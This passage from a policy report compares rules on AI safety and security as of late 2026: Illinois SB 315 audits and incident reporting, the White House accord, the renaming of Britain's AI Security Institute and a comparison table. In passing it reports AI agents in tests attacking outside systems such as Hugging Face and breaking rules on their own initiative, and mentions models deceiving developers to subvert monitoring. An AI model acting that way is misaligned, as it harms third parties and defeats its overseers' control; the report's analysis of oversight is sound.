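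It requires security mainly for model weights. The framework must describe "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from people inside and outside the company. Unreleased weights presumably include those of a model that customers can use but not download. However, theft of the weights is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. Security engineers would want to know much sooner, while there was still time to prepare for what the thief might do.

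It is unclear whether a developer would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The agents injured nobody, but the Act also treats a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring as a reportable incident. The deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not deception, so lawyers could dispute both conditions.

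The Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must normally send the state a summary of the risks from such use every three months.

#### What the auditors will check

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California and New York regulate the same companies but require no independent audit. In Illinois, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Anthropic might therefore be unable to use Accenture as its auditor, because the two have a joint business group, although the Act doesn't define "financial interest".

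The auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may protect its secrets and security by making them read on its premises, restricting their notes and forbidding copies. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. If developers used these powers broadly, an auditor might have trouble comparing one year's records with the last, and readers might learn little from the published report.

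The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements for frameworks, which is a narrower claim than saying its models are safe. The framework must describe how the company approaches each risk, but the Act sets no minimum standard for the approach. If a company promises to test each model's knowledge of biological weapons with 50 questions and does so, it could pass that part of the audit because it kept its promise. Yet even if a model refused all 50, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. The audit therefore addresses what Bloomfield and Rushby call the measured claim, in this case compliance, rather than the useful claim that the models are safe.

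A compliance audit can still find serious problems. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. Even without understanding the model, an auditor might have found the gap in OpenAI's procedures before the Hugging Face attack by asking who had to pause a test and on what evidence.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. The published audit report may worry developers more, since customers, insurers and courts can read it.

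### The White House accord

The federal government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page and quotes the president calling the approach "self-policing".

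Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and give an internal team the power to check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will check them again, and an independent board committee will oversee all of this. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise is obviously a response to the summer's breaches.

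All of this concerns harm the models might do. None of the four layers includes protecting the weights from theft, although a company might choose to add this to its controls. The layers also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method. One company could therefore hire a specialist to attack its sandboxes, while another hires an accountant to confirm that its monitoring team meets every week.

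The accord's advantage is speed. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. If they meet the auditor deadline, outside auditors will be at work a year before Illinois requires them. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

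Breaking a promise in the accord carries no penalty of its own. But Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. This could matter in the kind of lawsuit Qi and colleagues imagined, where a court must decide whether a developer followed best practice. The accord also acknowledges that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

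Illinois has left room for such a federal law. A developer could comply with federal rules instead of the state's if Illinois accepted them as substantially equivalent. The federal rules would have to cover incident reports and require independent audits about as strict as the state's, or stricter. The accord could hardly qualify as it stands, because it requires nothing.

### Why Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

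The AI Security Institute, whose agents attacked outsiders during tests in July 2026, was originally called the AI Safety Institute. The British government announced it in November 2023 at the first international AI Safety Summit and renamed it on 14 February 2025. According to Zhao, the stated reason was a stronger emphasis on national security and criminal misuse.

In its announcement, the government gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and the institute would work more closely with defence and intelligence bodies. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not otherwise change.

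The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, criticised the explicit exclusion of bias. An institute concerned with security might, for example, never examine the biased medical AI that Lin and colleagues describe, because nobody has attacked it and it endangers no state secrets. The government could reply that a small institute has to choose what to examine, and that other regulators already deal with discrimination. That reply is reasonable only if those regulators have the skills to test AI systems.

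The government seems to have used "security" in the new name to mean national security, which concerns threats to a country whatever their cause. The name fits neither of the definitions discussed earlier, because neither treats a criminal's use of a model to design a weapon as a security problem.

The institute has also kept working on problems that involve no malicious person. For example, its report on the July tests was about agents that broke rules on their own initiative. Its findings had no legal force under either name. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected that the British institute and its American counterpart use different methods. A common method would help a hospital that wanted to rely on these tests more than a better name would.

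The American body has changed its name too. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter conclude that the order changes very little for most companies for now, though it started work on a new legal definition that Congress could adopt.

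### The requirements compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. The entries for OpenAI refer to its framework of April 2025.

| Instrument | Safety | Security | Independent assurance | Conflicts between safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Yes | Yes, listed separately | Optional | Asks for balance, but gives no example of this conflict |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | Yes | For some systems; developers assess most listed uses themselves | Partly: developers must consider how the requirements interact |
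| EU code of practice (voluntary way to meet binding duties) | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, against stated attackers | Yes, with two exceptions | No separate duty |
| ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800 (industry standards) | Yes | Yes | For the most dangerous functions, but the assessor may work for the same company | Partly: the teams must communicate, but nobody has to decide |
| Anthropic's framework (the company's own) | Yes, for severe risks | Yes, for model weights | In some circumstances | No general procedure |
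| OpenAI's framework (the company's own) | Yes, for severe risks | Yes, for model weights | Optional | No general procedure |
| Illinois SB 315 (binding; audits from 2028) | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes, for unreleased model weights | Yes, every year | No, but developers may restrict auditors to protect security |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes, through monitoring | Covers hacking by models, not theft of them | Yes, but with no common auditor or method | No |
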